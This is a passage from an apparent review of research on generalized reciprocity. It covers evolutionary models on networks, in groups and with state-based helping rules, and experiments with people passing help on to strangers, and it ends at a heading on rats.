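With b = 1, c = 0.1, h = 0.8, g = 0.7 and m = 0.3, the population would consist of 44% reciprocators, 11% reputation-based agents and 45% defectors. For the three types to coexist, the two reciprocating shares must add up to less than 1, and the mixture must recover from small disturbances. Without mutation, the payoffs in the table imply that it recovers only if h is greater than g. Dubey and Chakraborty include a little mutation, which makes coexistence stable in more cases.

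A population of only reputation-based agents can resist the other two types if m(b − c) is greater than gb − hc. This condition is most likely to hold when reputation-based agents usually have good images and reciprocators usually have bad ones. For some values, both this population and the mixture are stable, and the starting shares of the types determine which one results.

### How reputation changes the best number of neighbours

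Dubey and Chakraborty then simulated finite populations on random regular networks, again with b = 1 and c = 0.1. Each link carried one interaction per generation on average, which left little room for direct reciprocity. At the end of a generation, agents could take on a neighbour's type, and the types of higher earners were more likely to spread. The three update schemes differed in how many agents changed at once and in which agents were reset to being grateful and having a good image.

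The table gives the number of neighbours at which reciprocators were most common in a population of 150.

| After each generation | Best degree without reputation | Best degree with reputation | Effect of reputation on the share of reciprocators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is replaced and starts afresh | 3 | 4 | Raises it |
| About 10% can change type, but everyone starts afresh | 2 | About 5 | Raises it |
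| About 10% can change type, and only new agents start afresh | 3 | 3 | Lowers it |

Adding reputation-based agents raised total cooperation in all three schemes, even the one in which reciprocators became less common.

The best degree was always low, though not always 3. Dubey and Chakraborty's explanation is that reciprocators with very few neighbours have trouble forming large clusters, while those with many have too much contact with defectors. Two neighbours were best when only a tenth of agents could change type and everyone started afresh, because clusters on a ring then lasted for many generations and had only two ends exposed to defectors. When the whole population changed at once, such clusters soon broke up.

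To test this explanation, they divided the average size of a cluster of reciprocators by the number of links between reciprocators and defectors. Without reputation, this ratio peaked in every scheme at the number of neighbours with which reciprocators did best. With reputation, they also included the clusters of reputation-based agents and the links between those agents and reciprocators. The measure then peaked at nine neighbours in the scheme where reciprocators did best with about five, so the trade-off explains the results less completely when all three types are present.

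### Why more reciprocators can mean less help

When only new agents started afresh, reciprocators did better without reputation than under either of the other schemes. With three neighbours, they outnumbered defectors. But in networks with many links, hardly any agents helped.

Most of those reciprocators were ungrateful. After a defector refused them, they refused everyone until somebody helped them, and few agents were left who would. They therefore behaved like defectors and earned about the same. In the large-population model without reputation, reciprocators earn hc less than defectors per encounter, so when few are grateful, selection against them almost disappears and mutation keeps them common.

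Dubey and Chakraborty's formula for the balance between selection and mutation makes it possible to compare the two effects. If each type mutates into the other at a rate μ, the share of reciprocators settles at

x = [ch + 2μ − √(c²h² + 4μ²)] / (2ch).

When a smaller share of reciprocators is grateful, reciprocators can become more common even as fewer agents help. With c = 0.1 and μ = 0.01, if every reciprocator is grateful, reciprocators make up 9% of the population, and all of them help. If only a tenth are grateful, reciprocators make up 38% of the population, but fewer than 4% of all agents help.

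The ungrateful state also explains why reputation made reciprocators rarer in this scheme. An ungrateful reciprocator refuses to help, which gives it a bad image. Reputation-based agents can't tell it from a defector, so they refuse to help it and it stays ungrateful. When everyone starts afresh each generation, the bad images disappear and every reciprocator is willing to help again. This reset has the same effect as a round of opening gifts, so it accounts for part of the cooperation in schemes that use it.

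To tell whether generalized reciprocity is working, an observer should therefore count acts of help rather than agents who would help others if they were helped.

In the large-population version of this model, reputation-based agents can spread without reciprocators because they earn m(b − c) from one another and lose nothing to defectors. Without reputation-based agents, reciprocators always earn less than defectors. When both are present, reciprocators might still add some cooperation, because they give without checking images and so can help a reputation-based agent whose image has suffered because it refused a defector. Dubey and Chakraborty did not simulate reputation-based agents and defectors without reciprocators, which would be the natural way to measure this contribution.

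### Meeting one's own type more often

Selective contact can favour reciprocators even when nobody knows anyone's reputation. *Assortment and the Evolution of Generalized Reciprocity* (Rankin and Taborsky, 2009) models a very large population of reciprocators, defectors and unconditional cooperators. In each round, every agent meets a new partner, and both decide whether to help. A reciprocator helps with probability a in the first round, and after that does whatever its last partner did to it.

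As in Peña and colleagues' model of assortment, an agent meets its own type with a fixed probability, here v, and otherwise a random member of the population. Although agents here also pass on refusals, the threshold is the same. Reciprocators can spread among defectors, and resist them once common, when

bv > c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, v must be above one third.

Unconditional cooperators also do better than defectors exactly when bv > c. When this holds, an act of help benefits the helper's own type enough to cover its cost, so an agent that always helps does better than one that helps only sometimes, and unconditional cooperators can replace reciprocators. When bv < c, defectors can replace reciprocators. In the donation game, generalized reciprocity therefore survives only with assortment that would sustain unconditional help even without reciprocity.

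Rankin and Taborsky found an exception when mutual help has diminishing returns. Suppose two agents who help each other each earn b − c + d, where d is negative. Reciprocators can then resist both rivals if

c − ad < bv < c − d(a + v).

Unconditional cooperators lose more from diminishing returns because they are more likely to meet partners who also help. The range of v that satisfies the condition is narrow unless returns diminish sharply. With b = 3, c = 1 and a = 0.5, it runs from 0.375 to 0.41 if d is −0.25, and from 0.5 to 0.75 if d is −1.

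Even inside this range, a population of reciprocators does not become fully cooperative. When everyone copies the treatment they last received, the share who help stays the same. If half help in the first round, half help in every later round.

Reciprocators can also be stable in a snowdrift game, where an agent who helps shares in the benefit, as when two drivers need to clear the same road. With a cost of c = 1 and v = 0.2, reciprocators who open with help 80% of the time resist both rivals if the benefit b is between 1.5 and 2.5. If they open with help only 20% of the time, they don't resist both rivals at any benefit above the cost.

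The model does not specify how agents come to meet their own type. Rankin and Taborsky suggest that offspring might stay near their parents, so that relatives often meet. But relatives who live together may compete for the same places, which can cancel the advantage. Assortment works best if agents help one another locally and compete more widely, for example by exchanging help before they disperse. Agents might instead recognize fellow reciprocators by a visible mark, but defectors could acquire the mark without helping.

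### Linking to similar agents

In *Network Homophily and the Evolution of the Pay-It-Forward Reciprocity*, Yen-Sheng Chiang and Nobuyuki Takahashi studied assortment on a network through homophily, the tendency of similar agents to link to one another. Their simulations had 100 agents, made up of generous cooperators, passers-on, classical cooperators and defectors, with b = 5 and c = 3.

Each type began on its own grid, where every agent had four neighbours of the same type. Chiang and Takahashi then moved some links so that they joined agents of different types. A reciprocator passed on as many acts of help as it had received in the previous round, each to a random neighbour. Every five rounds, each agent copied the highest earner among itself and its neighbours.

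When generous cooperators faced only defectors, they ended up as more than half the population if most of their links were to each other. A few links to defectors were useful, because defectors could then see how much the cooperators earned and copy them. With more such links, defectors took too much help and usually won.

Classical cooperators lost completely to defectors. They do not pass help on, so the help they exchange within their own group brings smaller gains. At this low benefit, homophily alone did not protect unconditional help, but it did protect cooperation when combined with passing help on. Generalized reciprocity therefore adds cooperation here. Rankin and Taborsky's result differs because each agent in their model makes one decision per round, so help does not multiply in the same way. In Chiang and Takahashi's model, an agent that receives three acts of help can give three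 in the next round.

With all four types present, Chiang and Takahashi used a search algorithm to find the arrangement of links that favoured each type most.

| Type | Average share in its most favourable networks |
|---|---|
| Generous cooperators | 70% |
| Passers-on | 78% |
| Classical cooperators | 93% |
| Defectors | 99% |

In their best networks, generous cooperators kept about 90% of their links among themselves, and the rest went to passers-on. Passers-on were the first to switch to generous cooperation, followed by classical cooperators and then defectors. These shares were achieved on carefully chosen networks, so they don't indicate what is likely on a typical one. The 93% for classical cooperators also shows that widespread cooperation does not require passing help on when more than two types are present.

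Raising the number of neighbours from 4 to 24 helped reciprocators in Chiang and Takahashi's simulations, contrary to the findings of Dubey and Chakraborty and of van Doorn and Taborsky. The extra links initially joined agents of the same type, so they gave reciprocators more partners who would pass help on. In a randomly mixed population, extra links lead mostly to whichever type is most common. The number of contacts therefore matters less than how many of them reciprocate.

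Chiang and Takahashi arranged the starting links themselves. Agents copied one another but could not choose new neighbours, so the model does not explain how reciprocators would find each other. Generalized reciprocity has the advantage of needing little information, but it would lose much of that advantage if reciprocators had to recognize one another first.

### Leaving a group that does not help

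Agents can also sort themselves by type without recognizing anyone if they leave groups where they receive no help. Ian Hamilton and Michael Taborsky modelled this in 2005, letting the tendency to cooperate through generalized reciprocity and the tendency to move evolve separately. According to Rankin and Taborsky, selection favoured reciprocators that responded to a refusal by refusing in turn or by leaving, and groups made up mostly of reciprocators eventually formed.

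*The coevolution of cooperation and dispersal in social groups* reports that the outcome depended on how likely an agent was to find a new group and how much it lost by being alone. Over most of the penalties for moving that Hamilton and Taborsky examined, agents that cooperated more moved less, but this was not true of defectors. This separated the two types and gave cooperative agents more partners who helped.

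A reciprocator needs the same information to leave a bad group as to refuse the next stranger, but leaving harms the group that refused to help rather than that stranger.

Leaving can support cooperation without generalized reciprocity. *Principles of cooperation across systems* describes a rule called Walk Away, under which an agent stays if things are good and otherwise leaves. When groups of agents use this rule, cooperators can come to earn more than defectors and take over a population of defectors. Where leaving is easy, generalized reciprocity may therefore survive because leaving already sustains cooperation. If agents sometimes cannot leave, refusing to help after being refused help at least limits their losses.

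### Keeping groups small

In a small group, help soon comes back to the giver because there are few people to pass it on to. *Evolution of cooperation by generalized reciprocity* (2005), by Pfeiffer, Rutte and colleagues, modelled agents who repeatedly met different partners within small groups and based each decision on their last encounter, whoever the partner had been. Cooperation could emerge and persist in this model. Dubey and Chakraborty likewise found that, without reputation, reciprocators did slightly better in very small populations, but only in the scheme where about 10% of agents could change type and everyone started afresh.

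A simple version, not taken from either paper, shows how quickly the advantage fades. Suppose groups form at random from a large population, and each reciprocator starts one chain of help in its group. Each helper helps another group member chosen at random. If the recipient is a reciprocator, the chain continues with probability 0.9. Agents compete across the whole population, with b = 3 and c = 1.

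| Group size | Share of reciprocators in the population needed to earn more than defectors |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 5 | 51% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 19 or more | Defectors earn at least as much at every share |

The required share of reciprocators rises with group size because larger groups are more likely to include a defector, and even one defector soon ends the helping. In a group of three reciprocators, a chain of help lasts ten acts on average. If one of the three is a defector, the average is less than two.

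Even in pairs, reciprocators must reach a critical frequency before selection favours them. Above about 18 members, a larger benefit or a longer interaction is necessary. If chains continue with probability 0.9, even a group made up entirely of reciprocators can resist a single defector only when

b/c > 1 + (N − 1)/9,

where N is the size of the group. The threshold is 2 for a group of ten and about 6.4 for a group of 50.

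Generalized reciprocity still matters in small groups, whereas assortment makes it redundant in the donation game. If groups form at random, unconditional helpers get lower payoffs than defectors whatever the group size, because helping lowers their own payoff without making others more likely to help them. Cooperation becomes advantageous because agents respond to earlier help. Direct reciprocity could also work in a small group, and Rankin and Taborsky point out that in a group of two, generalized reciprocity is the same as tit-for-tat. In groups of more than two, generalized reciprocity has the advantage over direct reciprocity only if agents cannot remember who helped them, or if the burden of remembering outweighs the benefit.

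## Tying an agent's helpfulness to what it has gained so far

In most models of generalized reciprocity, an agent responds only to its latest experience. It could instead keep a running total of its gains and losses and help more readily as the total rises. The total might represent an animal's fitness, a person's wealth or well-being, or a wireless device's battery charge. In *Promoting cooperation by preventing exploitation* (2018), Utkovski, Stojkoski and colleagues analyzed how this state-based rule behaves on a network.

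### Running the rule on a star

In each round, every agent asks one randomly chosen neighbour for help. Agent i agrees to requests with probability pᵢ, and each time it helps, it pays c and the asker gains b. If yᵢ(t) is the agent's payoff in round t, its running total is Yᵢ(t) = Yᵢ(t − 1) + yᵢ(t). The total sets the probability for the next round:

pᵢ(t + 1) = f(Yᵢ(t)).

The function f never falls as the total rises. Utkovski and colleagues suggest the logistic curve

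f(Y) = 1/(1 + e^(−κ(Y − ω))),

where ω is the total at which an agent agrees half the time and κ is the steepness of the curve. They then replace the random payoffs with their averages, which hardly changes the long-run result in their simulations.

Consider a star, in which four leaves each have a link to the centre and to nobody else. The centre receives four requests per round, because the leaves have nobody else to ask. Each leaf receives a request from the centre one round in four. With b = 3 and c = 1, the average payoffs are

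- 3 × (a leaf's probability) − 4 × (the centre's probability) for the centre, and
- 3 × (the centre's probability) − 0.25 × (the leaf's probability) for each leaf.

The table starts every total at 0, with κ = 1 and ω = 0.

| Round | Centre's probability of helping | Leaf's probability of helping | Centre's payoff | Leaf's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
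| 3 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.35 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 1.78 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 1.93 |
| Long run | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The centre loses in the first round and becomes less willing to help. The leaves gain and become more willing, which soon lets the centre recover. The centre's willingness settles at 0.75, where the 3 it receives per round equals what it gives up by agreeing to three quarters of four requests.

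The process settles like this only if agents adjust gradually. With κ = 3, the centre would overshoot and end up alternating between helping about 60% of the time and about 90%, though its average would still be 75%.

### Why no agent keeps losing

If an agent lost something in every round, its total would keep falling, and its probability of helping and its costs would fall towards 0. If it gained in every round, its total would keep rising and it would end up helping every time. In the long run, therefore, each agent either breaks even, or it makes a gain and always helps. Utkovski and colleagues call agents that break even weak and those that gain strong.

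If b is greater than c, every act of help raises the network's total payoff, so at least one agent must be strong. In a connected network, every other agent then helps at least some of the time. If b is less than c, help dies out.

This only keeps an agent from continuing to lose, though Utkovski and colleagues call it protection from exploitation. The centre of the star ends up with nothing while each leaf gains 2 per round.

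The protection also depends on the agent remembering its past payoffs perfectly. If b is 1.5 and the old total shrinks by 10% each round before the agent adds its new payoff, the centre of the star loses about 0.05 per round indefinitely, because old losses fade from its total as fast as new ones are added. With only two agents, no memory beyond the last round and a very steep f, the rule becomes tit-for-tat.

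### The neighborhood importance index

The number of requests an agent can expect per round determines whether it will help fully. Utkovski and colleagues call this number the neighborhood importance index. If dⱼ is the degree of agent j, the index of agent i is

zᵢ = the sum of 1/dⱼ over all neighbours j of agent i.

An agent has a high index if it has many neighbours who have few others to ask. In the network of eight people, Gil and Hana each have an index of 0.2, Ana and Ben 0.7, Eli and Fay 0.83, Dev 1.2 and Chloe 3.33.

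If everyone always helps, agent i receives b and pays czᵢ per round. It can keep this up without losing only if b/c is at least zᵢ. Everyone helps fully exactly when

b/c ≥ z_max,

where z_max is the highest index in the network.

To see why this is enough when b is greater than c, suppose that some agents helped less than fully, and let i be the one that helped least. Agent i must break even, so czᵢpᵢ equals b times its neighbours' average probability of helping. Since czᵢ is at most b, pᵢ is at least as high as that average. But no neighbour helps less than i, so all its neighbours must help with probability pᵢ too. The same argument applies to them, to their neighbours, and so on through the whole network. Nobody would then help fully, which is impossible because at least one agent is strong.

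With b = 3 and c = 1, Chloe's index of 3.33 is too high for her to help every time. She settles at helping with probability 0.9 and breaks even, while the other seven always help.

The average index is 1 in every network. If all agents have the same degree, each has an index of 1, and everyone helps fully whenever b exceeds c. Population size, clustering and the number of neighbours make no difference. Masuda's best-reply test and Ohtsuki and colleagues' rule for imitators give much higher thresholds for many of the same networks, because agents in those models can switch to defection when it pays better, whereas here an agent reduces its help only after losing.

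Full help requires a higher b/c when some agents have many more links than others. Utkovski and colleagues compared networks of 1,000 agents with an average degree of 8 and found that scale-free networks needed the highest b/c, because their hubs received many requests. At low b/c, however, scale-free networks had more agents who always helped than the other irregular networks, because many agents in scale-free networks have few links and seldom receive a request.

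### When donors choose whom to help

The burden of helping falls on hubs in this model because the agent in need chooses whom to ask. In *Cooperation dynamics of generalized reciprocity in state-based social dilemmas* (Stojkoski, Utkovski and colleagues, 2019), each donor instead picks one neighbour at random and decides whether to help, as in most models of chains of help.

In the star, the centre now chooses each leaf a quarter of the time. If everyone always helps, a leaf gains b/4 and loses c per round, so full help requires b/c to be at least 4. This threshold is the same as before, but now the leaves fall short of it. With b = 3 and c = 1, the leaves settle at helping with probability 0.75, while the centre always helps and gains 8 per round.

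For all eight people to help every time, b/c would have to be at least 5, because Chloe chooses Gil and Hana each only one time in five. With b = 3 and c = 1, Gil and Hana help 60% of the time and everyone else always helps. When agents calculated their best reply, Gil and Hana were the first to stop helping in the cascade of defections. Under the state-based rule, they cut back only until they break even, and the cascade never starts.

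### Public goods and other games

Stojkoski and colleagues extended the rule to any game in which an agent's payoff is a benefit that rises with other agents' helpfulness, minus a cost that rises with its own. For the game to be a social dilemma, they also require that, beyond some point, helping more lowers an agent's own payoff, and that extra help adds at least as much to the population's total benefit as to its total cost.

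They argue that the process then has a single attractor, which it approaches from any start in which agents are at least slightly willing to help. In that state, the agents' probabilities of helping add up to the largest total possible without any follower of the rule making a loss. The claim depends on help being worth more than its cost even when nobody else is helping, so it doesn't cover, for example, a joint project that produces nothing until most people contribute.

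In their main example, each agent divides its contribution equally among projects run by itself and its neighbours. Each project multiplies what it receives by α and gives the result to its owner or one of the owner's neighbours, chosen at random. On the star, a leaf gets back 0.79α for a full contribution of 1, so everyone contributes fully if α is at least 1.27. That is far below the threshold of 4 for donations, because the projects spread the centre's gains more evenly. In simulations, scale-free networks also reached full cooperation more easily in this game than with donations alone.

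Stojkoski and colleagues also cover the snowdrift game, in which a helper shares in the benefit. When the benefit exceeds the cost, followers of the rule help fully no matter how many others defect, because even an agent who helps alone has a net gain. A third example is a shared resource that agents harvest less heavily as their totals rise.

### Agents who meet in more than one network

People may lend money to some neighbours and give medical advice to others. Stojkoski and colleagues model this as a multiplex network, with a layer for each kind of interaction. Each round, an agent takes part in one layer and asks a neighbour in that layer for help. The neighbour can help only if it is taking part in the same layer that round. Each agent has one running total of its gains and one probability of helping across all layers.

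Full help again requires b/c to be at least as large as the highest index. An agent's index is now the number of requests it can expect, divided by the chance that the neighbour it asks is present.

Gains in one layer can sustain help in another where each act takes more from the helper than it gives the recipient. Suppose everyone has the same number of neighbours in two layers and spends half the time in each. Each act of help takes 1 from the helper in both layers, and gives the recipient 0.8 in the first and 1.5 in the second. If there were only the first layer, help would die out. With both, each agent gains 0.075 per round when everyone helps, so everyone goes on helping in both layers. They would gain more, 0.125, if they helped only in the second, but they can't do so because each agent has a single probability of helping that applies in both layers.

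Stojkoski and colleagues therefore also let agents choose layers, with a higher probability of choosing those where they had gained more. Agents moved to layers where they received fewer requests or had more helpful neighbours. This made it easier to sustain some cooperation but sometimes harder to sustain full cooperation, because agents followed their neighbours into layers where they themselves received many requests.

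They also ran the model on records of social ties between households in 75 Indian villages. They used four layers: help with decisions, loans of money, loans of rice and kerosene, and medical advice. More households helped fully when they could choose layers than when they divided their time equally, and any single layer did worse. The help is simulated, so the result does not show that villagers follow the rule.

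### What happens when some agents always defect

In the model where agents ask for help, suppose that agent i has dᵢ neighbours and only qᵢ of them follow the rule. It then receives help less often, but defectors still ask it for help. Utkovski and colleagues show that the remaining agents all help fully only if b/c is at least

(dᵢ/qᵢ) · zᵢ

for every one of them.

Suppose Chloe defects permanently, with b = 3 and c = 1. Gil and Hana can ask only Chloe for help, so they eventually stop helping. The index of each of the other five, adjusted for Chloe's defection, is no higher than 1.8, so they keep helping everyone, including Chloe. Three of her five neighbours still help her, and she gains 1.8 per round, compared with nothing when she followed the rule.

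Even Gil and Hana take a long time to respond. Gil gains 2.5 per round while Chloe is helping, so after 100 rounds his total is about 250. When Chloe stops, he loses only 0.2 per round by helping her, so he would help her for more than 1,200 rounds before his total returned to zero.

The effect of hubs on resistance to defectors is unclear. Utkovski and colleagues placed defectors at random and counted how often a network was left with no agents that always helped. This happened least often on scale-free networks. Stojkoski and colleagues placed defectors at selected positions and let donors choose recipients. In their study, helping died out completely more easily on scale-free networks than on the other two types they tested.

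### Would self-interested agents adopt the rule?

In both groups of simulations, all agents except the designated defectors already follow the rule. Utkovski and colleagues state that they do not consider competition between strategies, and the multiplex study starts from the premise that the rule has already evolved. The thresholds therefore give the benefit at which followers can help without losing. They do not show that an agent would do worse by abandoning the rule, and Chloe would do better if she abandoned it.

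The same is true where anyone can meet anyone, since defectors there always earn more than followers. With b = 3 and c = 1, followers still gain as long as they make up more than a third of a large population, so they go on helping. But if agents could copy higher earners, defectors would spread. Once fewer than a third followed the rule, the followers would start to lose and helping would die out.

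Stojkoski, Karbevski and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution of cooperation in networked heterogeneous fluctuating environments*, used a rule closer to self-interest. Each agent pools part of its resources with others and compares the growth of its resources with what it would expect if it never shared. Cooperation was always at least as high as an analysis of evolutionary stability predicted. But pooling in this model, unlike helping in the donation game, reduces the damage from random fluctuations. If two identical agents have average growth μ and fluctuations of size σ, pooling raises their long-run growth rate from μ − σ²/2 to μ − σ²/4.

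### A model in which the rule has to evolve

Barta, McNamara and colleagues (2011) did let the rule compete in *Cooperation among non-relatives evolves by state-dependent generalized reciprocity*, and found that it could evolve in small steps under a wide range of conditions, even in large groups. Huszár and Barta (2010) describe a version of the model from the same project in *A belső állapot szerepe a kooperáció evolúciójában* ("The role of internal state in the evolution of cooperation").

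Each agent in that version has a level of helpfulness and helps when the level is above 0.5. It inherits three traits, each between 0 and 1: its starting level, how much the level rises when it receives help, and how much it falls when another agent refuses. Giving help does not change the level. All three traits begin at zero, so nobody helps at first.

In each generation, the population splits at random into new groups, which prevents relatives or cooperators from staying together. Within a group, the model repeatedly picks one agent who needs help and another who can give it. If help is given, the helper loses 1 and the recipient gains 3. Agents who gain more have more offspring, who inherit a mixture of two parents' traits with occasional mutations. Offspring replace the 10% of agents who die in each generation.

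Nobody cooperates for many generations, and then help suddenly becomes common and remains so. Huszár and Barta explain the change in three steps:

1. Agents evolve a strong reaction to refusal, so that one refusal is enough to make a helper stop.
2. The reaction to help gradually strengthens until agents answer help with help.
3. Selection then strongly favours agents that are helpful from the start.

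The first two traits have little effect on payoffs while nobody helps, so they can spread by chance. An agent that later starts helping then needs to meet only agents that respond, not another agent that starts. For example, suppose one agent starts out helpful in a group of ten where everyone copies the last treatment it received. With these payoffs, it comes out ahead on average if the group has more than 54 interactions. In Van Doorn and Taborsky's model, responding could not spread before starting did, because both were parts of a single strategy.

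Long interactions also matter once help is common. Utkovski and colleagues summarize the condition from Barta and colleagues' model as

b/c > (v + n²)/(v − n²),

where n is the size of the group and v the number of interactions. With b/c = 3, v must exceed 200 in a group of ten and 5,000 in a group of 50. If v counts all interactions in the group, each member must be the one in need about 20 times in the smaller group and 100 times in the larger. Huszár and Barta report that cooperation evolved in large groups and with few interactions, but this formula suggests that a large group needs many.

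The n² comes from how slowly refusals spread. If each agent treats others as it was last treated, one permanent defector reduces the expected number of helpers by a fraction 1/[n(n − 1)] per interaction. That number falls to about 37% of its starting value after 90 interactions in a group of ten, and after 2,450 in a group of 50. The defector suffers only if the group stays together that long.

Cooperation could still collapse if agents stopped reacting to refusal, since defectors could then exploit them. Huszár and Barta argue that variation in the population prevents this, because some agents always refuse to help and selection therefore keeps favouring those that respond by refusing.

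Utkovski and colleagues cite Barta and colleagues' result as evidence that a state-based rule can evolve, but the two rules respond to defection very differently. In Huszár and Barta's version, one refusal can turn a helper into a refuser, so a defector soon reduces the help around it. An agent that adds up all its past payoffs may go on helping for hundreds of rounds after a neighbour defects, or indefinitely if it still gains overall from its other neighbours. The evolutionary result therefore supports a rule based on recent treatment, but does not show whether one based on accumulated payoff could survive the same competition.

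## Checking the rule against experiments with people and animals

The models assume that some agents follow generalized reciprocity and calculate what happens to them. Experiments can test that assumption by comparing how often people or animals help after being helped with how often they help otherwise. The Winnipeg drive-through case doesn't allow this comparison, because nobody knows how many of the 228 customers would have paid for a stranger's coffee anyway. Tsvetkova and Macy make the same objection to two earlier experiments, in which people who had received a gift were generous to others but might have been just as generous without it.

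Whether following the rule pays is a separate question. In most experiments, people who help go home with less money than people who refuse, because the experimenters prevent help from returning to the giver. Otherwise, the prospect of a return would give selfish participants a reason to help.

### Forty-five decisions per person

In *Transient nature of cooperation by pay-it-forward reciprocity* (2016), Horita, Takezawa and colleagues report an experiment with 131 students in groups of 17 or 19. At each decision, a student received 10 yen (about 8 US cents) and could keep it or give it up so that another student received 20 yen.

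Each student played two games. In the pay-it-forward game, students learned whether the previous person had helped them and then decided whether to help the next. In the reputation game, they learned whether the possible recipient had helped somebody else. The software gave each student a new name after every decision, so nobody could recognize a helper and repay the favour. Students made up to 45 decisions in each game.

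| Average share of decisions to help | Pay-it-forward game | Reputation game |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| After receiving help, or seeing that the recipient had helped | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| After a refusal, or seeing that the recipient had refused | 0.42 | 0.47 |

Averaged over the whole pay-it-forward game, students helped 42% of the time whether or not the previous person had helped them. Receiving help made a statistically significant difference only in their first two decisions. The odds of helping also fell with each round, by about 2% after a refusal and by nearly 4% after help.

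Personality mattered more than treatment. One or two months earlier, most of the students had answered questions about dividing money with a stranger. Those who preferred the largest joint total had 7.5 times the odds of helping in the pay-it-forward game. This preference made no significant difference in the reputation game, because selfish students also helped to protect their reputations.

Students who helped often in one game also tended to help often in the other, with a correlation of 0.50. But the strength of a student's response to the previous decision was not significantly correlated between the two games (0.10). The students therefore differed in generosity, but unlike the agents in many of the models, they did not divide into lasting reciprocators and defectors.

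### Why runs of help can look contagious

Several helpful acts in a row can look as if each one caused the next. Horita and colleagues tested this by working out how long such runs would be if each decision were independent of the one before. With a 42% chance of help every time, a run of exactly k acts should make up this share of all runs:

0.42ᵏ⁻¹ × 0.58.

By this formula, 58% of runs consist of a single act, 24% of two and 10% of three. About one run in 32 has five or more acts, even though nobody is responding to anyone else's act. The runs in the pay-it-forward game fitted this pattern, and so did the runs of refusals.

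In the reputation game, runs of helping tended to be longer than the average of 2.5 acts expected if people decided independently with a 60% chance of helping. The runs fitted a model in which people help 71% of the time after seeing help and 47% after seeing a refusal, which gives an average run of about 3.4 acts.

### One decision after one favour

People often pass help on in experiments where they make only one decision. In *Behavioral Intention Promotes Generalized Reciprocity* (Sun, Ye and colleagues, 2020), students received either 30 or 70 of another player's 100 tokens. Each student then divided 100 new tokens with a stranger. Students who had received 70 gave the stranger 49.9 on average, and those who had received 30 gave 42.6.

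Generous treatment raised students' own gifts by 12.7 tokens when they believed that a person had chosen the first division. When they believed that a computer had chosen it at random, the difference was only 1.9 tokens, which could easily be due to chance. The students were therefore responding to how someone had treated them, rather than to how many tokens they had. A second experiment, in which students divided interesting and dull tasks, gave a similar result.

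Tsvetkova and Macy analysed the decisions of 518 people online, who could each give up a $1 bonus so that a stranger could take part. Some participants got their own place through such a gift and others from the researchers, but the payment was the same. Among people who could not see what others gave, receiving a first gift multiplied the odds of donating by seven. The share who donated rose only slightly, because most people donated even without receiving a gift. For example, if someone already has a 90% chance of donating, multiplying the odds by seven raises the chance to about 98%.

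Further gifts had no additional effect. Tsvetkova and Macy suggest that people may feel they have met their obligation once they have donated. Horita and colleagues suggest instead that people pass help on out of gratitude, which soon fades. Either explanation fits an effect that disappears after one or two decisions, but neither experiment tested why it disappeared.

### Short rings and changing groups

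One-shot experiments thus agree with Horita and colleagues' results for the first two decisions. Some experiments with repeated decisions have found more lasting cooperation, but in small groups. In *Indirect reciprocity in cyclical networks* (2005), Greiner and Levati put people in rings of three or six. Each person could help the next, and the experimenters tripled whatever was passed on. Cooperation emerged, although strategic considerations and group size also affected it.

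Horita and colleagues point out that people in a short ring may expect their help to come back to them, as theory predicts it can in small rings. Self-interest could then explain why they help, so the result doesn't show that people would help in a large population. Horita and colleagues also concede that their own groups may have been small enough for students to act strategically.

In *Cooperative behavior cascades in human social networks*, Fowler and Christakis (2010) reanalysed an experiment in which people played six rounds in groups of four, and no two people met more than once. Each person had 20 units to keep or contribute to a shared project. Every unit contributed paid 0.4 units to each of the four members, so contributing a unit cost the giver 0.6 units but benefited the group. Neither the number of decisions nor the length of the ring fully explains the results.

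For each extra unit that one member of a group of four contributed, each of the other three contributed 0.19 units more in the next round, when they had new partners. Those partners then contributed 0.07 units more in the round after that. Fowler and Christakis estimate that one extra unit in the first round led others to contribute three more units over the whole game. Low contributions spread in the same way, and average contributions tended to fall from round to round.

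The estimates for distant effects are hard to reconcile with the direct ones. In a version where people could pay to punish others, Fowler and Christakis report an effect of 0.18 after one step and 0.06 after three. If influence passed from person to person at the one-step rate, it would be 0.18³, or about 0.006, after three steps. Extra routes between the same two people cannot account for this tenfold difference, because each participant has only 27 three-step routes, leading to at most 23 other people.

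Later studies disagree about how far cooperation spreads. According to Tsvetkova and Macy, *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (2013) found that cooperation spread to direct partners but not beyond them. *Low-cost, high-impact altruistic punishment promotes cooperation cascades in human social networks* (Bond, 2019) found that cooperation spread further when people could punish others severely at little cost to themselves.

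These group games also differ from a chain of help because people see three other contributions in each round, which Horita and colleagues think may explain the stronger effect. People also benefit from every contribution they see, so the experiments cannot separate gratitude from imitation. Tsvetkova and Macy found that the two can have opposite effects. People who saw many gifts became less willing to donate, but only if they had not received one themselves.

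### Changing the network

Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, tested whether clustering helps cooperation. In each game, they placed 24 people in a network where each person had five neighbours and spent ten rounds contributing to a project shared with them. The five networks ranged from four separate groups of six, with clustering of 1, to a randomly wired network with clustering of 0.09. Across 23 games, they found no significant difference in contributions between the networks. With three to eight games on each network, they could have missed a small effect.

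Four programmed players then replaced people in the network, each always contributing either everything or nothing. People gave more next to a full contributor and less next to a non-contributor. Triangles made neighbours' contributions more alike, but this lowered contributions as readily as it raised them.

In another set of games, Suri and Watts placed the full contributors in adjacent pairs. People two steps away gave no more than usual, and people next to two full contributors gave less than people next to one. Having more than one generous neighbour may have tempted people to take without giving.

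These experiments, like Masuda's calculations, suggest that clustering does little to help cooperation, but here the reason is that triangles strengthen both good and bad influences. Participants kept the same neighbours throughout and could repay them directly, so the experiments do not isolate generalized reciprocity.

More recent network experiments have tested other rules. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks*, studied 2,192 people in rings of two people and two programmed players. Participants saw what the possible recipient had given to someone else, but never what they themselves had received, so they could not give in response to being helped. They gave 0.38 tokens more for each extra token the recipient had given. When they knew that some players were programmed, they gave about half a token less out of ten.

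Neither this study nor the experiment on fair offers by Han and colleagues shows how hubs or communities affect people who pass help on.

### Rats that pull for strangers

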